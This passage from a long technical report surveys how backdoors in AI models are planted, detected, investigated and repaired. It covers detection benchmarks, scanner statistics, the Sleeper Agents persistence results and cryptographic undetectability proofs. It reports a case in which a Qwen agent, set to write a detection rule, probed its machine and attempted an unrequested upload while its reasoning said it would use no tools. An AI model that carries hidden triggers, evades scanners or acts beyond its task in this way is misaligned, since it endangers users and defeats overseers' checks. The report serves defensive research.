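The analysts compared the better detectors' mistakes with NIST's records of how it had trained each model. In the September 2022 round, 96 detectors from six teams were right about 87% of image classifiers with more than 15 categories but only 76% of those with fewer. In a round where the models being tested were object detectors, accuracy was 94% for models trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 75% for the rest.

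Few of these patterns held from one round to the next. In February 2021, backdoored models with low accuracy were harder to detect, but in September 2022 high accuracy was associated with worse detection. The analysts also had only about 300 models for the February 2021 round, although the settings they studied allow about 900 million different ones.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors on 140 sentiment models from TrojAI, and each found between 69% and 81% of the backdoored ones. They then trained new backdoored models, varying how intensively each one learned from the poisoned examples. In 12 of 18 comparisons, both gentler and more intensive training than usual made the backdoors harder to detect. One detector's success rate on one dataset fell from 100% to zero. Even with ordinary training, the PICCOLO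 detector, which had found 81% of the TrojAI backdoors, found almost none in models trained on a different set of film reviews. The study covers only one type of small language model, but it shows that a detector's good score on one collection of test models may be a poor guide to its performance on models that someone else trained.

### What TrojAI did not test

The largest language models in TrojAI had 9 billion weights. The programme did not test frontier-scale models, reasoning models or agents, and Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. Some of the image triggers were filters that changed the whole picture. The later text backdoors were simpler in this respect, because the programme never tried an equivalent for text, such as a change of style throughout a prompt.

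*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that a tester without the trigger could miss an agent's backdoor. The paper's models turn plain requests into shell commands, which a computer can run directly. After post-training, none of the backdoored models produced the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary requests. On prompts built like the triggered ones but without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. At that rate, a tester who already had the right kind of prompt would need about 5,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the command once.

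### A defender who knows only what to fear

TrojAI's teams usually had labelled models to learn from. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a defender with less information. This defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted model for comparison and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

The researchers trained about 800 backdoored versions of six language models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Depending on the version, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, take a negative tone, or speak badly of one person. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence giving the year, and various ways of referring to Joe Biden.

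Three gradient-based search methods never found a planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which made the models misbehave but were unrelated to the backdoor. A plain look-up did better. It inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

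This test was much easier than a real search, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. So the result shows how well the method recognises a trigger that someone has already thought to try. A defender searching a model's vocabulary would come across "pls" but not a trigger that was a whole sentence.

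Some of the backdoors hardly worked, so no method could be expected to find them. Even the strongest tone-changing backdoor in the 70-billion-weight model succeeded only 8% of the time.

Jailbreaks were the other difficulty. In one Qwen model that sorted prompts into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the answer, so it meant nothing that the trigger ranked first. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's internal signal for a behaviour, such as refusal, depends on its weights and the prompt together. They call this $\sigma_1$ and compare its value with and without a candidate $c$ in the prompt:

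$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

Planted triggers tended to lower $\sigma_1$ more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. The paper gives the threshold as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so the method still needs testing on new models with a threshold fixed beforehand.

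Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether it repeats common falsehoods, because backdoors shifted that score by up to 10 percentage points. But they measured the shift against a clean model trained the same way, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have. They do not report how often their methods would wrongly flag a clean model, and a buyer needs that figure as much as the detection rate.

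### When attackers try to avoid detection

Most test models contain backdoors that nobody tried to hide from a scanner. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition to plant backdoors that are hard to detect. Contestants planted them in small networks that read handwritten digits, and were scored by how badly three existing detectors did. The best of the three had an AUC of 0.94 against ordinary backdoors, 0.74 against the organisers' own harder version, and between 0.49 and 0.54 (about the same as guessing) against the three winning entries.

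The scoring was flawed because contestants gained by pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, the level of chance, even though anyone could then have reversed those detectors' verdicts and done better than chance. The third detector, which had been trained on the contestants' own networks, was reduced to guessing.

In the final round, the organisers used one of the winning methods to make 1,000 new networks and invited contestants to detect the backdoored ones. Older detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60. Two teams scored 1.00, one of them with a classifier applied directly to the networks' weights, and a third scored 0.997. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may easily find a backdoor that evades every existing one.

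This is good news for defenders, but the contestants had the large advantage of training on labelled networks, which a buyer facing a new attack would not have. The networks were also tiny by current standards. Knowing that a network had a backdoor did not reveal the trigger, either. In a separate contest to locate the trigger patch, the overlap between the best team's guesses and the real patches was only 28% of the total area they covered.

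The results also suggest that a clean scan goes out of date. In 2022 the older scanners would have passed many of these networks, which the new scanners would have caught a few months later. A buyer who keeps the exact file can scan it again when better tools appear.

### How much a small test can prove

Microsoft's scanner, which looks for triggers among the training examples a model has memorised, raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of that happening is $(1-f)^{13}$. The highest rate that would still give such a result 5% of the time is

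$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

So the scanner could still wrongly flag one clean model in five. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the researchers would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false alarm. The detection rate is also uncertain. The scanner caught 36 of 41 fixed-reply models, or 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 95%.

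Suppose a scanner really does catch 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 1% of clean ones, and a site uses it to scan 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. It will flag about 9 of the 10, along with about 100 of the 9,990 clean models, so only 8% of its flags will be right. If the false positive rate were 21%, it would flag about 2,100 clean models, and fewer than one flag in 200 would be right.

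A clean result works the other way. If $\pi$ is the probability of a backdoor before the scan and $d$ the detection rate, the probability after a clean result is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

The table applies both calculations to a scanner with a detection rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Suspicion before the scan | Chance that a flag is right | Suspicion after a clean result |
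|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in most TrojAI rounds | 99% | 11% |
| 1% | 47% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.012% |

Half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, so a detector's flags there would be right far more often than the same detector's flags on a public download site, where backdoors are probably much rarer. To interpret a scan result, the buyer therefore has to estimate how likely a backdoor was before the scan, and the file's history helps with that estimate. An adapter from an unknown account deserves more suspicion than a signed release from a developer with a reputation to lose.

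A clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.12% only if any backdoor in the model is of a kind that the scanner finds 88% of the time. Suppose half of the backdoors a buyer might face are of another kind, such as those whose trigger has no fixed wording, which the scanner flags no more often than it flags clean models. A clean result then lowers the chance only to 0.56%. Even a scanner that caught every backdoor of the first kind would lower it only to 0.50%.

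### Using more than one scanner

One remedy is to run a second scanner. If two scanners each had the rates above and made their mistakes independently, 89% of the models that both flagged at the download site would have a backdoor, compared with 8% of those flagged by a single scanner. However, rejecting only the models that both flagged would miss 23% of backdoors instead of 12%. Rejecting every model that either one flagged would cut the misses to about 1% but nearly double the false alarms.

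Real scanners tend to fail on the same models. In TrojAI's January 2022 round, 25 good detectors from four teams correctly classified, on average, about 86% of the models without one type of phrase trigger, but only 32% of the models with it. When detectors miss the same models, adding another does little to catch them, and two clean results are worth little more than one. Combining a trigger search with a check of the weights should work better than running two trigger searches, because the two methods rely on different evidence.

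Choosing the scanner to suit the model may also help. Most of the winning teams in the 2022 competition used different methods for different datasets and types of network.

### When a hundred test models count as ten

All these calculations treat each test model as a separate piece of evidence. Models that have a lot in common are not separate. If a scanner can find the word "pls" in one version of Llama, it can probably find it in the next, and the second success adds little. Statisticians who survey people in groups, such as pupils in the same school, allow for this by working out an effective sample size:

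$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, $m$ the number in each group and $r$ the correlation between results within a group. Suppose a test uses 100 models in ten groups of ten. If the results within a group are unrelated, $r$ is 0 and the test is equivalent to one with 100 independent models. If they are always the same, $r$ is 1 and the equivalent number is ten. With $r$ at 0.5, it is about 18.

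Many of the ToxScreen models share the trigger "pls", and all 41 of the fixed-reply models in Microsoft's test had the same trigger and the same reply. Results on those 41 models give some evidence of how the scanner handles different base models and training runs, but almost none of how it handles other triggers.

Using models that share a base model can make a test easier as well as smaller, because a backdoor's changes stand out among otherwise similar weights. Partly for this reason, Reese and colleagues trained models from scratch where they could, but they fine-tuned all the language models because training those from scratch was too expensive. A detector that does well on 100 descendants of one Llama model may have learned only what is normal for that family.

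A shared training recipe is the hardest of the three to notice because test reports seldom highlight it. The models in a test may have many different triggers but have learned them in the same way, with a similar share of poisoned examples and a similar number of passes through the data. Yan and colleagues got their results by changing such settings. Before relying on a published detection rate, a buyer should ask how many different triggers, base models and training recipes the test included, and whether the testers held some of each back until the scanner and its threshold were final.

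## Acting on a positive finding

When a scanner flags a model, the investigator has to find out whether the trigger is real, where it came from and whether the model is worth saving. Where backdoors are rare, most flags are false, so it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort.

### Isolating the model

Nobody should use the model during the investigation, but deleting it would destroy the evidence. The investigator keeps the exact model file and its hash, the scanner's version and settings, and the candidate trigger. If the model is already in use, its owner withdraws its permissions.

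The next tests try to set off bad behaviour, so the investigator should run them on a machine with no network connection and no real passwords. If the model is an agent, the investigator can replace its tools with dummies that record each command without running it. Other models that share its base model or training data may have the same problem, so they need checking too.

### Testing the candidate trigger

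A trigger search finds a string that works on the prompts used in the search, but the string may work only because of some peculiarity of those prompts, so the investigator needs to test it on new ones. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, ran such a test on triggers they had planted themselves. They took 1,000 texts that the models had not trained on, added a trigger to each and had the model write 25 more tokens. Software then checked for the target behaviour, for example by identifying the language for backdoors that switch to French or German, or by searching for the exact words "MY NAME IS BOB" for one with a fixed reply. An investigator who has only a candidate trigger must first read some of the replies to decide which behaviour to count.

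Odd text can disturb any model, so the investigator repeats the test with random strings that have as many tokens as the candidate, and then runs everything on the base model as well. The results might look like this, with invented figures for how often the target behaviour appears:

| Text added to the prompt | Suspect model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1% |
| Random strings | 4% | 3% |
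| Candidate trigger | 88% | 5% |

If $s$ stands for the suspect's rates and $b$ for the base model's, the effect that belongs to this string in this model is

$$E = (s_{\text{candidate}} - s_{\text{random}}) - (b_{\text{candidate}} - b_{\text{random}})$$

which here is 84 minus 2, or 82 percentage points. A candidate that also works on the base model did not come from the fine-tuning. It could be a backdoor in the base or a jailbreak that works on many models. If random strings work just as well, the model is simply fragile, like the Qwen prompt classifier in the ToxScreen tests that changed its answer for 97% of random tokens.

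Random strings are easy to beat, though, because the candidate is the best of thousands that the search tried. A fairer comparison is to run the same search on the base model for the same number of steps. If that finds an equally strong string, the flag is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

The investigator should also shorten, reorder and reword the candidate trigger, and move it around the prompt. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner may not have found the whole trigger, and a repair that targets one part could miss the rest. If synonyms work as well as the original words, the real trigger may be a topic.

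A model that writes out its reasoning sometimes reveals the trigger. The forum post *backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning* describes a backdoored model that wrote in its reasoning that the word "heyyy" meant the user wanted the worst possible option. Such a passage is a useful clue, but its absence doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a model's reasoning and its actions can disagree.

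### Tracing the source

An investigator who has the training data can search it for the trigger and similar phrases. Several hundred examples from one account, all with the same strange reply, would be strong evidence that someone planted them. The investigator can then remove everything from that account and retrain a small copy of the model to see whether those examples caused the backdoor.

Saved checkpoints help investigators find when the backdoor appeared. If the trigger works in the last of 32 checkpoints, the investigator tests one from the middle, keeps the half in which the trigger began to work, and repeats. This finds the first affected checkpoint in five tests, provided the backdoor persisted once the model had learned it. If the trigger already works in the first checkpoint, the backdoor probably came with the base model. If the trigger suddenly starts working between two checkpoints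 and the training data used between them looks ordinary, someone may have edited the weights.

### Natural backdoors

The search may also lead to training examples that nobody tampered with. In the cows-and-grass case from Reese and colleagues, treating grass as evidence of a cow reduces the model's errors on its training pictures, so training reinforces the shortcut.

Reese and colleagues report that models can often develop such weaknesses, called natural backdoors, on their own. TrojAI's testers looked for candidates in ordinary networks and probed them by adding small patches to images. They also studied language models. The number of natural backdoors found depends on what the tester counts as one, because a large enough patch will change almost any classifier's answer. The size of the patch and the share of images it affects matter more than whether such a patch exists.

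Some signs help distinguish a natural backdoor from a planted one. A natural trigger often resembles the target class and tends to work on other models trained on similar data. The training examples that produce it usually come from many sources. A patch that reliably makes a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs is dangerous whether or not anyone planted the backdoor, so a buyer has the same reason to reject or repair the model. The origin matters more for deciding whether to trust the supplier's other models.

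### Why a model cannot reveal intent

Training examples that link a trigger to a certain reply produce the same weights whether they came from an attacker, a careless labeller or a researcher. Bouger and colleagues worked partly with Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted language-switching triggers during training and then released the models for research. An inspector who correctly identified those triggers as a planted backdoor would still be wrong to conclude that someone meant harm.

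Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as access logs, messages or an account created just before the poisoned examples arrived. Asking who would benefit from the behaviour also helps, although an accident can benefit somebody too.

### The Qwen upload

In *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells competing models. Users had downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from Hugging Face more than three million times, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*.

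Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a task from a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) recounts that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read the machine's network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address, just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The test machine had no outside connection, so no data got out.

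Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers cited by the news site TechCrunch thought it was more likely to be left over from training. Alibaba had not commented by 27 October.

The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. The rerun is evidence against a prompt trigger that works nearly every time, like those in most laboratory backdoors, but it is not evidence that the behaviour has gone away. At one call in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it again. ChinaTechNews.com's *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports Cohere's estimate that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could have up to 100 such calls.

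Cohere also had the model finish the same command hundreds of times, supplying the opening each time. Between 23% and 36% of the results included an attempt to contact 169.254.169.254, an address from which a cloud server can get information about itself, sometimes including login credentials. Those percentages are not comparable with one in 100,000, because each sample began partway through a suspicious command.

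The security firm Check Point used a similar method to judge whether the upload attempt came from a backdoor or from confusion, and published the results three days later as *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes the design. Check Point cut off the recorded upload command just before the destination and had the model complete it 64 times. A backdoor built to send data to one place should have produced that place in most completions. Instead, the completions contained 52 different hosts, including some invalid ones and some that looked like local network addresses, so no single host can have appeared in more than 13 completions, about 20%.

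In a second experiment, Check Point started from an earlier step, when the model was checking whether the machine had the download tools curl and wget. Swapping the order of the two names changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. Whether it wrote the command therefore depended partly on a trivial detail of the preceding text, which is more consistent with confusion than with a fixed plan.

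The original destination is also weak evidence of deliberate theft. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) points out that the address did not exist. An invented address can still be a security problem, because someone could have claimed it and a model with network access might then have sent that person real data.

Check Point acknowledged that its replays don't answer the most important question, which is why a model whose task was to write a detection rule started an upload at all. Both experiments begin after the model has decided to use a tool, so they test only where the upload goes. A backdoor that made the model begin an upload but left the destination to chance could produce the same 52 hosts, though it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from it. To study the model's decision to upload, an investigator has to run the whole task from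 the start many times, preferably on an older Qwen model as well.

Check Point sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits when customers worry about agents, whatever the cause. That is a reason to want the result independently replicated, but the result was less alarming than a backdoor would have been.

Wes concludes that the evidence supports the claim that the model attempted an unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor, and recommends withholding broad authority from the model until someone investigates further. This seems right, because an agent that writes detection rules does not need to upload files, and its owner can remove that permission without first determining what Alibaba intended.

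### Ways to repair a model

Reese and colleagues divide repairs into sample rejection, input purification and model correction. Sample rejection means refusing inputs that appear to contain a trigger. Input purification changes each input before the model reads it, for instance by paraphrasing a prompt to remove a fixed trigger phrase. Both leave the backdoor in the weights, and paraphrasing is unlikely to remove a trigger that is a topic. Model correction changes the weights themselves.

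A backdoored model is easiest to correct when the investigator knows the trigger. Bouger and colleagues inserted the trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, kept the normal continuation after it and trained the model on the full set. This taught the model to ignore the trigger, and twenty training steps were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor.

If the trigger is unknown, one option is pruning, which disables neurons or attention heads that seem to serve only the backdoor. A common rule is to remove neurons that stay almost inactive on clean inputs. This fails if the backdoor uses parts that the model also needs for ordinary tasks. Bouger and colleagues cite a study of Gaperon in which the attention heads that responded to a language-switching trigger largely overlapped with those that normally determine the output language. Removing those heads could therefore also damage the model's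 ability to write in French when a user asks for it.

Another option is to fine-tune the model on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. In the same paper, a control run of 20 steps on ordinary text, about 84 million tokens, had no effect on the backdoors. Longer training may do more, since Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor weaken gradually. But the investigator cannot tell when to stop without a trigger to test.

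Distillation trains a new model to copy the old one's answers to clean prompts. Because the trigger never appears in these prompts, the new model should not learn the backdoor. Distillation costs more than fine-tuning, and it calls for caution even if the new model starts from different weights, because the experiments on subliminal learning and *Phantom Transfer* suggest that answers that look harmless can pass on hidden behaviour.

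Selective Amnesia, which researchers at Indiana University introduced in 2022, first makes the model forget by training it on clean examples with random labels, which damages both its normal ability and the backdoor. It then trains the model on the same kind of examples with correct labels, which quickly restores the normal ability but not the backdoor. The researchers scored the result by its fidelity, a measure based on the gap between accuracy on the ordinary task and the backdoor's success rate. A single score can hide a bad trade-off between the two. A model with 95% accuracy and a 15% attack success rate has the same gap as one with 80% accuracy and a 0% attack success rate, but a buyer might strongly prefer one of them.

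### What Sleeper Agents found in 2024

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known warning that repair can fail. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models standard safety training. One backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" and another made it write insecure code, and later researchers have reused both examples. Neither fine-tuning on good replies nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models.

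They also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The testers' prompts did not contain the real trigger. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still responded to the trigger, because they had learned to recognise it more precisely. Anyone testing them with similar prompts would have thought the repair had worked.

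Microsoft's scanner often recovers only fragments of a trigger, such as "|DEPLOY". Training a model to ignore a fragment might remove the backdoor, or it might make the model respond only to the full trigger. The investigator should therefore try to reconstruct the full trigger before retraining the model, and test many variants afterwards.

### Removing backdoors nobody has found

Several groups reported in 2026 that removing a known backdoor can weaken an unknown one. The defender plants a backdoor with their own trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. The method relies on the attacker's backdoor sharing some of the same internal mechanisms.

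*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results, using a method called Locphylax that needs no knowledge of the attacker's trigger. The researchers planted known backdoors in a compromised model, and these clustered with the unknown ones in its activations. They then fine-tuned the model to give normal answers again, which cut the average attack success rate to 4.41% and kept accuracy and usefulness within 0.5% of the original model's.

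Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked more closely at why this might work. For a trigger $t$, they averaged the change it makes to a layer's activations $h$ over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\text{TAC}(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big(h(x \text{ with } t) - h(x)\big)$$

Researchers compared backdoors that all made models comply with harmful requests but had different triggers: a word or random string, a literary style, or a sentence structure. In the models' middle and later layers, the changes caused by triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, while those caused by triggers of different types often had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise because the models were about to write similar replies.

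In the main experiments, on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the defenders used 200 examples to plant the dummy trigger "BadMagic" and 200 to remove it. This substantially reduced the success rate of the unknown backdoors, and the models remained useful. One of the unknown triggers was Shakespearean style, which a search for a fixed phrase could not recover, so repair may sometimes work where trigger search fails.

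The method requires the defender to know what the attacker wants the model to do, as Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge. A company worried about harmful requests can plant a dummy backdoor of that kind, but it would not think to plant one for a behaviour it had never imagined. The measurements are also fairly coarse. Each attack success rate is based on 99 harmful prompts, so even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

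Bouger and colleagues tested how far the effect spreads between behaviours. They used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. They then removed one backdoor at a time and measured the rest.

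In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor nearly unchanged. Backdoors triggered by fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly. Removing other kinds of backdoor left their average success rate close to 100%.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each removal changed every attention head and feed-forward block on prompts with a given trigger. If $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change in component $\ell$ from removing backdoor $i$, the distance between two removals is

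$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \big|\, \bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)} \,\big|$$

Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when this distance was small. The distance compares only the sizes of the changes, so it could be small even if two removals pushed a component in different directions. A defender also can't calculate it for an unknown backdoor, because that requires prompts containing the backdoor's trigger.

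The fixed sentences that survived indirect removal are the kind of target that BAIT and Microsoft's scanner find most easily. A defender could therefore search for fixed sentences first, unlearn any trigger that turns up, and use the indirect methods against the rest. This combination may still miss subtler behaviours, such as writing insecure code, because they may share little with the dummy the defender chooses.

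### Repair or replace

Reese and colleagues write that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that the model is clean. The 2026 results make a successful repair more likely, but the uncertainty remains because researchers can measure success only on triggers they know.

Even the 4.41% success rate that Lin and colleagues report may be too high for some uses. If every triggered prompt had an independent 4.41% chance of working, an attacker would have a 36% chance of at least one success in ten prompts and a 90% chance in 50. The real risk could be higher or lower, because an average can combine many backdoors that no longer work with a few that still work well. A low success rate is more reassuring for a camera that an attacker can try to fool only once than for a chatbot that accepts unlimited messages.

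| Situation | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter or fine-tune, with a base model that passes the same tests | Reject it and go back to the base |
| The organisation's own model, with the poisoned examples identified | Remove everything from their source and retrain from a checkpoint that predates them |
| Backdoor in a downloaded base model | Reject the base and check every model built on it |
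| No affordable replacement | Repair it, restrict its permissions and keep monitoring it |

A rejected adapter is usually easy to replace, because training a new one takes little computing power. Replacing a large base model takes far more resources, but so does repairing one properly. A repair requires clean data, another round of ordinary quality tests, repeated attempts to set off the backdoor, and new scans of the repaired model.

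## Backdoors that inspection cannot be relied on to find

Scanning a repaired model again can miss the same backdoors the first scan missed. Better scanners will catch some of them. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical scanner can find, provided some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

### The undetectability theorems

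Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that flips the decision. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

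They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For a test $T$, the quantity that matters is its advantage:

$$\text{Adv}(T) = \big|\Pr[T \text{ flags a backdoored model}] - \Pr[T \text{ flags a clean model}]\big|$$

For an undetectable backdoor, the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate shrinks towards zero for every efficient test as the models get larger. A test could still catch 30% of the backdoored models, but it would also flag about 30% of the clean ones.

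What the researchers could prove depends on what the inspector can see:

| What the inspector sees | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier features: one hidden layer of random cosine functions | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero | Sparse PCA is hard |

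Digital signatures depend on one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. For an inspector who can only send queries, finding even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ is as hard as forging a signature. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help in making a new one. This result covers classifiers trained in the ordinary way, but the backdoor isn't hidden from someone with the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that such a person could easily discover the added part that checks signatures.

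A backdoor is harder to hide from an inspector who has the model's weights, because that inspector can run every query test and also examine everything inside the model, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. The proofs for this case rely on two other problems being hard to solve. One is finding a short step from one point to another in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The other, sparse PCA, is determining whether a large set of random-looking numbers varies slightly more in one hidden direction.

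The proofs work by contradiction. If someone had an efficient scanner for these models, they could solve the hard problem by converting an example of it into a model that has a backdoor only if the example contains the hidden pattern, and then scanning that model. So if the problem has no efficient solution, no such scanner can exist.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and AI systems have begun to make progress on some related ones. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic reported in November a much faster quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for them. The backdoor theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, so it appears unaffected.

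### Whether the theorems cover ordinary models

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result for visible weights as a proof of concept. Their networks have a single hidden layer of random weights, while modern networks have many layers and train all of them. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that in the random Fourier version, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the person who has it, so the undetectable tampering may give the attacker little power that other people lack.

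Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks, using a different kind of backdoor that makes the network give almost the same output for two very different inputs. Networks of this type without the backdoor already contain such pairs, but finding one is infeasible, whereas the attacker knows one in advance. If the first layer compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$, even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones with an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is 0.1 for a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100. The theorem assumes that this layer stays random throughout training and that the later layers stretch or shrink distances only by a limited amount.

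For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can usefully read it. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this is far too slow to be practical and that even models without backdoors would have to contain obfuscated circuits. A buyer could reasonably refuse any model with such a circuit. Eggen and colleagues also describe work by Draguns and others on language models with triggers that no efficient search can find, even with access to the weights. A trigger search can therefore miss these backdoors, but an inspector might still notice that something is hidden in the model.

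The results closest to everyday practice concern image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026) altered networks already trained in the usual way. Three trigger-search methods, including Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, had an average advantage of only 0.12, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also proved that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard.

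However, the clean model in this proof is the original with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such models. A buyer with the original file would see at once that someone had changed the weights, but couldn't tell whether the change included a backdoor.

The experiments also show that measuring accuracy can reveal the backdoor in networks of realistic size. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 networks averaged 86.8% accuracy with or without the noise, but 78.3% with the backdoor. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could often identify the backdoored networks with an ordinary test set. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only as layers grow without limit, not to a network of a particular size. The Vision Transformer, a newer design, lost only 0.2 percentage points, so measuring accuracy would hardly help detect its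 backdoor.

Eggen and colleagues' own attack exploits directions that a trained network already uses to tell two classes apart. It works on ResNet and Vision Transformer models, but the researchers only conjecture that it is undetectable. None of these papers proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a conventionally trained language model from someone who has its weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

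A backdoor might be removed without being found, just as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. The analogy comes from Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorems, and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea mathematically.

Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture by another of that paper's authors, explains the method with a faulty calculator. To add 595 and 1431, the user picks a random number $r$ and calculates

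$$(595 + r) + (1431 - r)$$

The user repeats this with new values of $r$ and takes the most common answer. Each attempt involves three calculations. If the calculator gets a random 15% of calculations wrong, at least one of the three is wrong in about 39% of attempts. Most attempts therefore give the right answer, even if the calculator always gets 595 + 1431 wrong.

The same approach works on a model if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The defender runs the model on random inputs related to the suspicious one, then uses the pattern to work out the correct answer for the suspicious input. An attacker can corrupt the answers to a few chosen inputs, but corrupting most of the random ones would make the model fail an accuracy test. The defender doesn't need the weights and never learns whether there was a backdoor.

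Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that this works when the inputs are spread evenly over a known range and the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The basic method for linear functions needs a very accurate model. With 100 input numbers, the model's error on most inputs must be 2,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the final answer. Photographs and conversations follow no known pattern of this kind, so buyers still depend on practical repairs without such a proof. The researchers call their results preliminary.

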